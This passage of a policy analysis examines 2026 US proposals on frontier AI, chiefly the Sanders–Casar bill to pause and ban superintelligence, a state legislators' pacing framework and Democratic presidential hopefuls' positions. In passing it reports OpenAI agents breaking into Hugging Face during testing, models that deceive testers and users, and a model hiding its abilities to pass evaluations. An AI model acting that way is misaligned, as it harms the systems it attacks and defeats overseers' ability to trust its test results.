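A licensing requirement could be much stricter than anything in the table. If the law required companies to prove they could control a model before training it, and none knew how to prove that, all frontier training would stop until someone found a way.

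The safety wing's bills avoid this because they mostly make the government prove that a model is dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can demand a hearing at which the Commerce Secretary must justify the order. If the evidence is unclear, the company goes ahead, whereas a strict license or a pause would make it wait. Who has the burden of proof matters a great deal for frontier AI because the evidence may stay unclear for years, and a model that hides its abilities could make its test results look reassuring.

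When a rule applies matters almost as much. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill restricts only giving outsiders access to a model. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a release license would have come too late. A law meant to prevent that kind of accident has to cover training or internal use, as the FRONTIER Act and Wiener's platform do.

Wiener would set minimum safety standards and have outsiders verify that developers meet them. Courts could stop a developer that repeatedly and willfully broke the standards, but they might not be able to stop one that tried hard and still built something dangerous. If the standards required reliable control and nobody could achieve it, every company would be violating them, and courts would have to decide whether continuing to train was a willful violation.

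These Democrats have practical reasons to prefer conditions to a pause. Every major laboratory has already promised to protect the public from catastrophe, as Wiener's campaign notes, so a law that enforces those promises is hard for the companies to attack. Audits and incident reports also give regulators information they would need to write good rules during a pause. Republicans have also joined all three main federal bills. However, this approach works best if the first serious failures are small enough to learn from.

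### After the summer of 2026

The state legislators changed their position most. In February, Wiener thought SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By June, his campaign said that "transparency is not enough". On September 3, the day Sanders and Casar announced their pause bill, he joined Bores, Gounardes, and Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois in asking the companies to pace development until safety research catches up.

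Lawmakers behind state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to negotiate a joint "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. They were reacting to the Hugging Face attack and to the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener. Gounardes's office announced the request under the headline *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (2026).

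*Pacing* is weaker than a pause. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, likened a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine, in a comparison Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The five legislators set a condition much like that of a pause, because they wanted the companies to cooperate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable systems. But they let the companies decide how fast to go in the meantime. They also said the agreement should not replace government action, and did not mention the Sanders–Casar bill.

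Safety-focused legislators in Congress changed their positions less. Trahan responded to the Hugging Face attack in July by calling for federal standards that "balance innovation and safety", and Lieu spent August promoting the kill switch. Semafor reported that by September 10, senators from both parties were drafting another safety bill, while Sanders and Ro Khanna pushed for something stricter. Khanna wanted criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. This would be a true licensing requirement, but it would apply only at release.

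Besides the antitrust risk, a company that refuses to join a voluntary agreement could overtake those that do, and outside verification can expose cheating but can't punish it. Congress could address all three problems by authorizing the agreement and making every frontier developer follow it. The five legislators would then have a binding limit on the speed of AI development, and they would need to say whether it could ever require a pause.

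## The Sanders–Casar bill to pause frontier AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require a pause from the day it became law. Sanders and Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, the same day the five state legislators asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement. They introduced it on September 23. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sanders comparing AI development to a race toward a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes." By that comparison, a pacing agreement would only slow AI development when it needs to stop.

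### From data centers to a ban

Sanders had been worrying for months about both job losses and catastrophe. His March data center bill would restrict only construction, but its summary, *Section by Section* (2026), quotes Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots "will replace all jobs" and his remark that AI is like "summoning the demon". It also quotes Dario Amodei, who expected AI to displace up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power".

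Sanders had already called on the heads of the AI companies to stop in August, so Axios described the September 3 announcement as "a renewed demand for a pause". The permanent ban was new, and Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day as the announcement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can reason as well as humans.

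Other members of Congress responded to the summer's accidents with much milder bills. Also on September 3, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal agency publish voluntary safety guidelines for organizations that use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

### Which training runs would stop

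The pause covers "advanced" AI, which Stan reports the bill's summary defines as any system trained with $10^{25}$ or more computing operations. To get a sense of the size, suppose that a company has 10,000 chips and that each performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. It would reach the threshold in about a month:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{4} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}$$

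A company with 200,000 of the same chips would need about a day and a half. The pause would therefore stop many developers well behind the leaders. Congress Docket notes that the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill sets its threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$.

The bill's drawback for the anti-monopoly wing is that it would mostly keep weaker companies from catching up, because it forbids their large training runs as well as the leader's. But the rule is simple to apply, since a regulator can estimate how much computing a run will use before it starts.

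The low threshold also leaves a margin for better training methods. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing each year to get the same ability. After two years, a legal run just under $10^{25}$ would produce a model that takes almost $9 \times 10^{25}$ today. Legal models would therefore keep improving during a long pause, and they would pass today's best models sooner if the threshold were set at the frontier.

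### The day after enactment

A company that sells a model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations might have the chips and data ready for a successor that needs twenty times as many. The day after the president signed the bill, the company could not begin that training run. It would also have nobody to ask for permission, because the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would not exist yet.

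The pause applies to development, so the company can still sell its current model, as long as that model doesn't count as superintelligence. It can also train smaller models, run experiments below the threshold and finish its data centers. Updates to the current model are harder to classify. Developers often improve a model after release by training it further, and this one is already past $10^{25}$. If the law treats an update as new development, the company could not retrain the model even to fix a safety flaw.

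Meanwhile, the president would have to nominate a secretary, the Senate would have to confirm the nominee, and the department would have to hire people and write rules, with scientific advice from a board of AI experts. Stan reports that the pause would end when the department was "fully staffed" and had set clear rules.

The company would then apply to the department for a charter, which any business that builds or sells advanced AI would need. According to Roll Call, it would also have to submit a plan before developing the model and get the department's final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor the model throughout. So the bill replaces the pause with a fairly strict licensing system that requires permission for both the company and its model.

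The process could take years. If, to use invented figures, the department needed 18 months to open and write its rules, and three more to grant the charter and review the plan, training would begin 21 months after the signing. With four months of training and three of final review, the public would get the model after 28 months, when it might otherwise have taken six. The first 18 months would be the largest part of the delay, and the company would have no control over them.

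The president would have a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. The day before the bill was introduced, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly again that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A president with that view could appoint a secretary who shares it, adopt lenient rules and end the pause within months. Opponents of AI might be able to prolong the pause indefinitely if the Senate refused to confirm a secretary or Congress refused to fund enough staff. Government departments nearly always have vacancies, so the companies' lawyers would argue over what "fully staffed" means.

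### Could the ban cover models already on sale?

The permanent ban would continue whatever happened to the pause, and its reach depends on the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors seem to have narrowed that definition during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar published at the announcement, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan describes the introduced text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

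Suppose a regulator tests a model against experienced professionals on 100 kinds of mental work, and the model beats them at 35, ties with them at 30 and loses at 35. The wording of the September 3 summary would ban the model because it matches or exceeds the professionals at 65 kinds of work, which is surely a broad range. The introduced wording would allow it because it beats them at only 35. Against average adults, the same model might win at 80 and be banned under both wordings.

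Models already on sale write code, solve mathematics problems and translate between dozens of languages better than most people. A court could well have decided that the best of them were superintelligence under the September 3 wording. Under the introduced wording, its decision would probably depend on whether it compared them with ordinary people or with specialists.

In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the technology blogger Ganglani (2026) argues that no current model comes close, because the best ones still fail at tasks a competent intern can do. But a system can fail at some tasks interns find easy and still beat people at most tasks. A prosecutor could also quote Brockman's remark about GPT-6 Astra to the jury.

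A company whose model met the definition would have to stop selling it, and the new department would supervise the model's destruction. Casar presumably doesn't want that to happen to today's chatbots. He told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems and was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. The sponsors may have changed the wording for this reason. They could reduce the doubt further by naming the tests and the group of people models are compared with, or by telling the department to choose them.

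A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No company can check this directly, so experts would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as whether the system can hack or copy itself to other computers, and they would often disagree. Ganglani thinks a narrow model that could design a deadly germ would arguably qualify, although it could not carry out an attack by itself.

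The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence more tightly than the Sanders–Casar bill does. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the definition includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, and Congress Docket lists superhuman cognitive performance as another element. A model that answered every question brilliantly but did nothing between questions might not qualify. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also uses the term mainly to tell officials what to study, so a slightly inaccurate definition would do little harm. The Sanders–Casar bill attaches prison terms to its definition, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

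### Weapons help, deception and self-modification

The bill also covers systems that are on the way to superintelligence. Roll Call lists three of its "superintelligence precursor characteristics": the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. It is less clear how the law would treat such a system. Casar emphasized a ban on systems that display these characteristics. But the September 3 announcement from Sanders's office had also given the department the job of supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could repair a system and keep it.

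Current models sometimes deceive the people who use and test them, and developers don't have a reliable way to train this out. So even under the milder version, if the department refused to approve any new model that could deceive humans, it might approve none for years after the pause formally ended.

Self-modification raises a different problem because it comes in degrees. Ganglani points out that developers already use a weak form of it, software that automatically searches for the best training settings. Piper described a much stronger form, in which OpenAI and Anthropic plan to hand most of their research to AI. A ban that covered those plans would slow the companies a great deal even without the pause. The department would have to set the limit somewhere between these two cases.

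### Dissolution, prison and treaties

A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani explains as a court order to dissolve the business. He compares this with the European Union's AI Act, which he says has a maximum fine of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. A company with $40 billion in revenue might accept a 7 percent fine, $2.8 billion, as the price of releasing the best model first, but it could not treat dissolution the same way.

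Judges might hesitate, though, to dissolve a company whose models run in hospitals and banks, and its directors would know that. Prison is probably the more believable threat. Individuals could get up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties would also apply to attempts to evade the pause, so an executive who moved a training run abroad would risk prison.

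The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and would support them with measures such as export controls. American companies would have to stop without waiting for those agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause at home before other countries have agreed to one. Sanders wanted Trump to raise the subject with Chinese President Xi Jinping, who was on a state visit to Washington that week.

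### The companies' own promises

The sponsors' best argument rests on the AI companies' own promises. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if its safeguards fell behind. In 2025, Meta promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" in similar circumstances. The companies have therefore accepted that a halt is the right response to some dangers. Sanders and Casar say those dangers have arrived and the companies have done nothing meaningful to honor their commitments.

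As evidence, they point to the summer's accidents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. They also mention that people have used AI to create new viruses. Sanders told reporters he feared a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. If the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, he said, "it is irresponsible in my view to allow them to move forward".

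A legal pause would also solve a problem that the companies' promises can't. If three companies have each promised to halt and only one decides that the time has come, its customers will move to the other two, which will keep building the models it was worried about. It would lose a lot of business without making anyone much safer, so each company has reason to decide that its own systems are still under control. A law would stop all three at once and take the decision away from people who profit from going ahead.

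Casar argues that the country already treats other businesses this way. He says advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" and that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". He has a point about new drugs and aircraft, which need federal approval before sale. But the comparison supports the bill's permanent licensing system better than the pause. Drug companies may keep developing new drugs while the government reviews earlier ones, and regulators know roughly what a safe drug looks like. The sponsors would answer that nobody knows what a safe superintelligence looks like, and that the country should have the regulator in place before anyone gets closer to building superintelligence.

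The argument that companies have lost control of their AI also fits some companies much better than others. A developer training its first $10^{25}$ model, years behind OpenAI, may never have lost control of anything. The bill would stop that developer anyway, because it applies regardless of how careful a company has been.

### Jobs, billionaires and the ban

Casar wants Democrats to become "AI populists". *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) quotes an interview from earlier in the year in which he complained that the party was "in the wilderness" on AI. He wanted it to side with workers who expect AI to enrich a handful of billionaires and leave everyone else "poorer, less safe and less free". In this argument, safety is part of an economic complaint that the same few companies are taking the risks, replacing the workers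 and keeping the money. Sanders likewise says that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future of humanity.

The September bill's conditions for ending its pause are narrower than those in the March data center bill, which would have banned construction until Congress passed a law protecting working families, privacy and civil rights as well as the future of humanity. The September pause would end once safety rules were in place. If a new model could replace a million clerks but posed no danger of catastrophe, the department would have little reason to reject it, unless the rules required it to consider jobs. Separate bills address such job losses through Casar's jobs tax and Sanders's public fund.

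The permanent ban may do more for workers than the pause. An AI that beats people at most mental tasks could do most office jobs, so banning it would limit how much work AI could replace. It would also prevent any company from getting rich by owning such a system. Sanders and Casar present the ban mainly as protection from machines that people can't control, but it would be the strongest job protection in any bill Democrats have offered.

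The bill would also forbid some of what Casar hopes for. Specialized drug-discovery tools could continue as long as they showed none of the precursor characteristics. But a general system that did most medical research better than scientists would probably be illegal, even if it was completely obedient, because the bill bans superior intelligence itself.

### Support in Congress, companies and advocacy groups

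Roll Call's report on the bill's introduction names no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar. Other members can add their names until this Congress ends in early January, and in late November Food & Water Watch was petitioning them to do so. Its petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists the bill as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate.

Food & Water Watch, an environmental group rather than an AI safety organization, endorses the pause itself. Its petition asks Congress to prevent superintelligence and to pause advanced AI, and warns that top AI scientists see a greater than 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

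*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that some current employees at AI companies also support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, regards superintelligence as a gamble with extreme stakes and thinks people should not take it. Swante Scholz, who writes software for Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support carries more weight than an ordinary signature because they know the technology and could lose work if the bill passed. However, Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer, and both men's remarks concern superintelligence rather than the pause.

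In September, Sanders's office named no union as a supporter of the bill. Among union leaders, Weingarten has come closest to supporting it. Ten weeks after the bill was introduced, she called for a pause.

The sponsors also want presidential candidates to commit themselves. On the day the bill was introduced, Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that Sanders had said "candidates have got to start talking about it now". Wu also found that progressives in Congress considered the bill a top priority for Congress and for the party's potential nominees.

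### How the Progressive Caucus could adopt it

Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus but can't commit it to his bill on his own. The caucus had not endorsed the bill by mid-November. To make support for the bill an official caucus position, he could survey the members and try to get a supermajority, as happened with preemption in 2025.

A super-majority would be hard for a bill like this one to win. If the threshold were two-thirds and 90 members replied, 60 would have to agree, and 31 could block a position. Some members also belong to the New Democrat Coalition, and even Khanna, Sanders's ally on stricter rules, did not endorse a pause when the bill came out.

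The vote on preemption was also easier to organize. Republican leaders were considering adding the language to a defense bill that Congress had to pass, so members had a deadline and only one question to decide. Labor, state legislators and critics of the technology companies could all take the same position for different reasons. Members who back the Sanders–Casar bill have to accept all of a ban, a pause, a new cabinet department and long prison terms, and until January a Republican Congress will decide whether the bill gets a vote.

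Casar could make the decision easier by asking the caucus about the pause alone. He could also wait until he and Sanders reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, when Democratic committee chairs could schedule a hearing and members would have a practical reason to choose a side.

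## Party leaders and presidential hopefuls: regulation without a halt

In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they supported Sanders's call for the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None embraced it. Only one gave a direct answer, and about half didn't reply, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. The next month, Sanders told presidential candidates that they had to start talking about superintelligence.

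Almost nobody criticized Sanders either, but that is weak evidence of private sympathy, since few politicians would want to go on record in favor of machines that humans can't control. Sanders had also not yet announced his bill and was asking company leaders to halt voluntarily, so a candidate could have supported that idea and still opposed a law.

Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing a pause. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he asked. He then turned to energy, calling for permitting reform and for big technology companies to pay for grid upgrades. Axios had also asked about a data center moratorium, and he seems to have meant that more than a halt to training models.

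Others were also more comfortable discussing data centers and electricity bills. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona opposed data centers in communities that don't want them. The offices of Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker cited a bill to make data centers cover their own energy costs. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff said the congresswoman was leading the moratorium bill in the House, but declined to comment on halting the technology. Khanna said he had recently discussed AI with Pope Leo.

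Several governors had a standard position on data centers, but no comparable one existed for frontier models. Andy Beshear of Kentucky told Axios that data center developers should pay for all their power, pay their fair share of taxes and win the community's support. Pritzker, Shapiro and Wes Moore of Maryland later made similar demands.

### The proposals of September

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, many Democrats spoke about the models themselves. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) cites a count of 22 politicians, all but three of them Democrats, who answered Coxon's post within a day by calling for legislation. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat* (Colvin, 2026) reports that President Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and described himself as the only guardrail AI needs. His response made the subject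 easier for Democrats, who could now take the danger seriously and attack the president at the same time.

Some conservatives suspected coordination. In the Federalist column *You Know The AI Panic Is An Op*, Lyman (2026) argued that leading Democrats had all discovered the threat in the same few days and with the same talking points. Coxon's resignation explains the timing well enough, and the Democrats' proposals differed more than Lyman suggests.

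| Hopeful | Date in 2026 | Proposal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocasio-Cortez | March | A national moratorium on building AI data centers | Axios |
| Moore | During the year | Data centers that pay their own way and have local support | Axios |
| Pritzker | About Sept. 9 | "Immediate action from the industry and Washington" | Beeton |
| Murphy | Sept. 9 | A regulatory system that lets research continue | Beeton |
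| Khanna | Sept. 9 | A federal agency, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models | Beeton |
| Ossoff | Sept. 12–13 | Inspectors in frontier labs, legislation and an AI treaty | Colvin |
| Buttigieg | Sept. 13 | Federal regulation like that for nuclear energy or aviation | Beeton |
| Harris | Mid-September | A slower pace, safety standards and a treaty with countries like China | Lyman |
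| Shapiro | Sept. 17 | Federal rules requiring outside oversight and more transparency | Colvin |
| Newsom | Sept. 18 | Faster work on outside oversight and "kill switches" in California | Colvin |

None of these proposals is a pause, and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut came close to ruling one out. He accused the companies of "a blind race to build a death machine first", but he thought regulation could easily solve the problem while research continued. If he is right about the race, it seems very optimistic to expect an easy solution.

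Khanna perhaps went furthest, in Beeton's judgment. Within a week of asking for certification, he also told Politico's Playbook that "we need to ban self-improving AI", a remark Lyman quotes. Like the limits Piper and Yglesias wanted, that ban would be narrower than a pause. Khanna had also passed up two good opportunities to endorse a halt: the Axios survey and the announcement of the Sanders–Casar bill.

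Governors Newsom and Shapiro both said that states can't regulate AI alone. "Washington, D.C. needs to do its job," Newsom said on his podcast. Governors had been much quieter nine months earlier, when Trump issued an order against state AI laws. Common Dreams reported in December 2025 that observers were asking whether industry lobbying explained the Democratic governors' silence. New York legislator Alex Bores told Colvin in September that he was encouraged by the "vibe shift".

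Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, describe a study that measured that shift in nearly 30,000 X posts and 3,868 press releases by 21 possible contenders from January 1 to October 15. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often. Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation, commissioned the research. The study counted mentions of technology in general, and those in press releases clustered around data centers and bans on phones in schools, so it gives little indication of what the contenders would do about frontier models.

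Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for Senate in Michigan, made the clearest call for a pause, telling a town hall on September 11 that "we need to all hit pause". Colvin reports that El-Sayed wanted to halt frontier research, create a new regulatory agency and turn AI companies into public benefit corporations, which have a legal duty to consider the public good as well as profit. El-Sayed won the seat and joins the Senate in January. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, called for a slowdown three days after the town hall, so it is hard to tell how much El-Sayed's position helped or hurt him.

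### Jeffries and a slower pace

Hakeem Jeffries had also shifted his position by September 13, when he called for "decisive action now" to "slow down the pace of development", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). Harris similarly wrote that "we must responsibly slow the pace of frontier AI development". Both pointed out that industry leaders had already accepted the need for a slowdown, so they could ask for one without opposing the companies.

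But neither gave a speed. A company that doubles the computing it uses for its largest training run every six months would be using 16 times as much after two years. A law that allowed one doubling a year would hold it to four times as much, and the company would still be building more capable models. A rule could also set a waiting period between models or limit how much research AI does. Jeffries could support any of these and oppose a pause without contradicting himself.

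Harris urged Trump to seek a treaty that would "limit the speed" of AI development and set global standards for testing. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, would stop American companies first and leave negotiations for later. Harris's approach avoids giving China an advantage, but while Trump is president it depends on him, and he calls the warnings a hoax.

Barack Obama also urged Democrats to take up the issue that week, but he was more doubtful about stopping AI. "We can't stuff AI back in a box," he said in a statement Lyman quotes. He called for "concrete proposals, laws and regulations" on safety, jobs and children, and for the benefits to be shared widely.

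### The commission and its missing plan

The commission Jeffries set up has the job of turning all this into a party program in the House. Its three leaders have backed quite different bills. Ted Lieu backs the AI Kill Switch Act, Valerie Foushee co-sponsored Casar's tax on AI companies, and Josh Gottheimer wants voluntary guidelines for organizations that use AI agents. When the commission was new, Foushee told Axios it would focus on making sure "every American shares in the benefits of AI", while Lieu wanted to get a federal standard through Congress.

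In June, Lieu told Roll Call that the commission would have a framework for Jeffries by the end of the year, ready for a Democratic majority. In August, Axios complained that the party had yet to set out its vision for AI, and called this a failure of leadership that also made investors more uncertain. In early December there was still no sign of the framework.

The commission has been clearer about what it opposes. On June 4, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft, published to collect comments before the sponsors introduced a bill. It would have written existing federal AI programs into law. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would also have blocked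 state AI laws for three years.

The commission rejected it the same day, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks. Roll Call reported that the AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, also opposed the preemption clause. Trahan had faced heavy criticism over the clause before the draft came out.

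If the draft had become law in January 2027, states could not have enforced the laws it covered until 2030. Illinois is due to require its first outside audits in 2028, so a clause broad enough to include them would have blocked the first two years of audits. By 2030, the companies might have been several generations past the models the legislators had in mind.

Trahan still had a reasonable case. She said the threats from AI were "growing by the day", and a federal law would cover states with no rules of their own. It would also need Republican votes while Republicans controlled Congress, and many of them wanted preemption in return. But she might have given up the state laws without getting those votes. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favored preemption but said he would look to a different Republican, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation.

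Labor, civil liberties and safety groups could work together on this because none of them had to give anything up to stop the draft, and they didn't have to agree on what Congress should do instead. The AFL-CIO could keep asking states for workplace rules, and the safety group could keep asking them for rules on frontier models. To support a pause, though, the AFL-CIO would have to accept that some of its members might lose construction work.

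Lieu also wants a federal standard, and he mostly objected to how Trahan had pursued one. "In Congress, you have to build a consensus," he told Roll Call, and he included outside organizations in that consensus. This is sensible advice for passing a bill, but if the commission follows it strictly, the building trades alone might be able to keep a pause out of the framework.

### The request to cancel the recess

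By September, Lieu and Trahan were on the same side. On September 16, they joined Sam Liccardo and George Whitesides of California in leading a letter from 107 House Democrats, about half of the party's House members. The signers asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, according to Stan's *Action, not vacation* (2026). Johnson signaled the same day that the recess would go ahead.

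Lieu and Trahan also appeared with Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, fellow members of the bipartisan House AI Caucus. The four called voluntary self-audits by AI developers inadequate. They had also written to Johnson and Jeffries, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) presented the letter as a joint effort by both parties. Three months earlier, Lieu and Trahan had disagreed about how much state law to give up in exchange for a federal law. They could agree on urgency in September because nobody was asking them to settle that disagreement.

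A day later, Jeffries and two other House Democratic leaders, Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar, made the case themselves. Clark called AI "an American issue" and "a global issue". Trahan said Democrats had proposals ready.

The letter is good evidence that Democrats wanted Congress to act, but weak evidence of whether they supported a pause. A signer could have been thinking of Gottheimer's voluntary guidelines, Trahan's outside assessments or Casar's halt. The letter was also easy to sign, because Republicans controlled the schedule and were unlikely to force a vote.

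### Plans for the new Congress

Democrats will control the schedule in Congress from January. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Even at those totals, and with every Democrat in favor, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to get through the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so they would then need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

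Democrats' early plans are to regulate AI with bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models and liability for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, named protection from higher energy bills as one of his priorities. Trahan plans to have independent experts judge leading models against safety standards, and wants to make clear that companies can be held responsible when their AI systems act harmfully. Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation.

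None of those plans would halt frontier development, but they would frighten some investors. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because traders feared that the new Congress would slow AI.

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could put AI rules into bills that Congress must pass every year. That would avoid a separate veto fight, because Trump would have to accept the rules or reject the whole bill. Republicans considered the same tactic for preemption in 2025. This approach suits a short testing requirement much better than a bill that creates a cabinet department. Democrats would also have to be willing to delay a defense or spending bill over the AI rules.

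Committee chairs can summon witnesses and demand documents without Trump's signature, and Casar has already said that AI executives should testify under oath. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had done things its designers did not intend. As committee chairs, they could back such requests with subpoenas. The answers might strengthen the case for a pause or show that the companies have better control of their AI than their critics think.

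Some Democrats want a special committee on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, who described AI as "a true existential threat", asked Senate Republicans in September to create one. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes a committee drawn from both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research, in which AI builds better AI. The center is a think tank close to the party's establishment, so its proposal shows how far this worry has spread beyond Sanders. A select committee could bring together work now divided among committees on commerce, science, defense and other subjects. But such committees usually only investigate and make recommendations, and setting one up can be a way to put off a decision.

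The size of the majority could make agreement harder. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to fracture because many different kinds of Democrats won, with little consensus among them. They also think the party needs AI policies that voters will feel in their daily lives before 2028. Voters would notice lower electricity bills much more easily than a pause that prevented a catastrophe.

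### A regulator like those for aircraft and reactors

Khanna asked for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". Buttigieg, who oversaw the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as transportation secretary, made the same comparison four days later. The comparison appeals to a cautious candidate because both industries keep operating under regulation. But the nuclear and aviation regulators work differently, in ways that matter for a pause.

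A manufacturer can build and fly test aircraft before the FAA certifies a new design to carry passengers, but a nuclear company needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission before it starts building a reactor. Applied to AI, the aviation approach would let a company train and test a model but require approval before release, while the nuclear approach would require approval before training. Khanna's penalties for releasing an uncertified model follow the aviation approach, although he also worries about self-improving AI, which could become dangerous before release.

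An agency also needs a standard for approval. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect any system failure that would destroy the plane to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate that rate from tests of the parts and decades of accident reports. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for a frontier model escaping human control. Licensing would amount to a pause if the agency demanded one anyway, and the agency would approve nearly everything if it accepted a company's word that the risk was low.

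Another problem is how the agency would respond to an accident. In 2019, after two crashes, the FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months while other aircraft kept flying. That worked because the main fault lay in one design. Frontier companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so if one model deceived its operators and caused a disaster, the others might have the same flaw. The agency would need the power to take them all out of service, and neither Khanna nor Buttigieg has said whether it should have that power.

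The two industries also began under opposite rules. Private airplanes were already carrying mail and passengers when Congress introduced federal licenses for pilots and aircraft in 1926, and early aviation had a great many crashes. Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear energy in 1946 and did not let private companies run reactors until it created a licensing system in 1954. The Sanders–Casar bill follows the nuclear example by prohibiting first and licensing later. A candidate who wants AI companies to keep training while Congress builds the agency follows the aviation example.

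## Is the danger real, and would a pause reduce it?

A pause makes sense only if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and pausing would make one less likely. Leading Democrats now mostly accept the danger. According to Beeton, Pete Buttigieg said on NBC in September that "of course" he believed AI threatened humanity. But he and Chris Murphy, who talks of a "death machine", doubt that a pause is the right remedy. Buttigieg wants federal regulation, and Murphy wants the research to continue.

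The people who doubt the danger itself are mostly writers, academics and organizers on the left. Few of them hold office, but progressive members of Congress get many of their ideas and volunteers from the same circles, so these doubts could affect whether Casar's wing ever adopts his bill.

### Skeptics on the left

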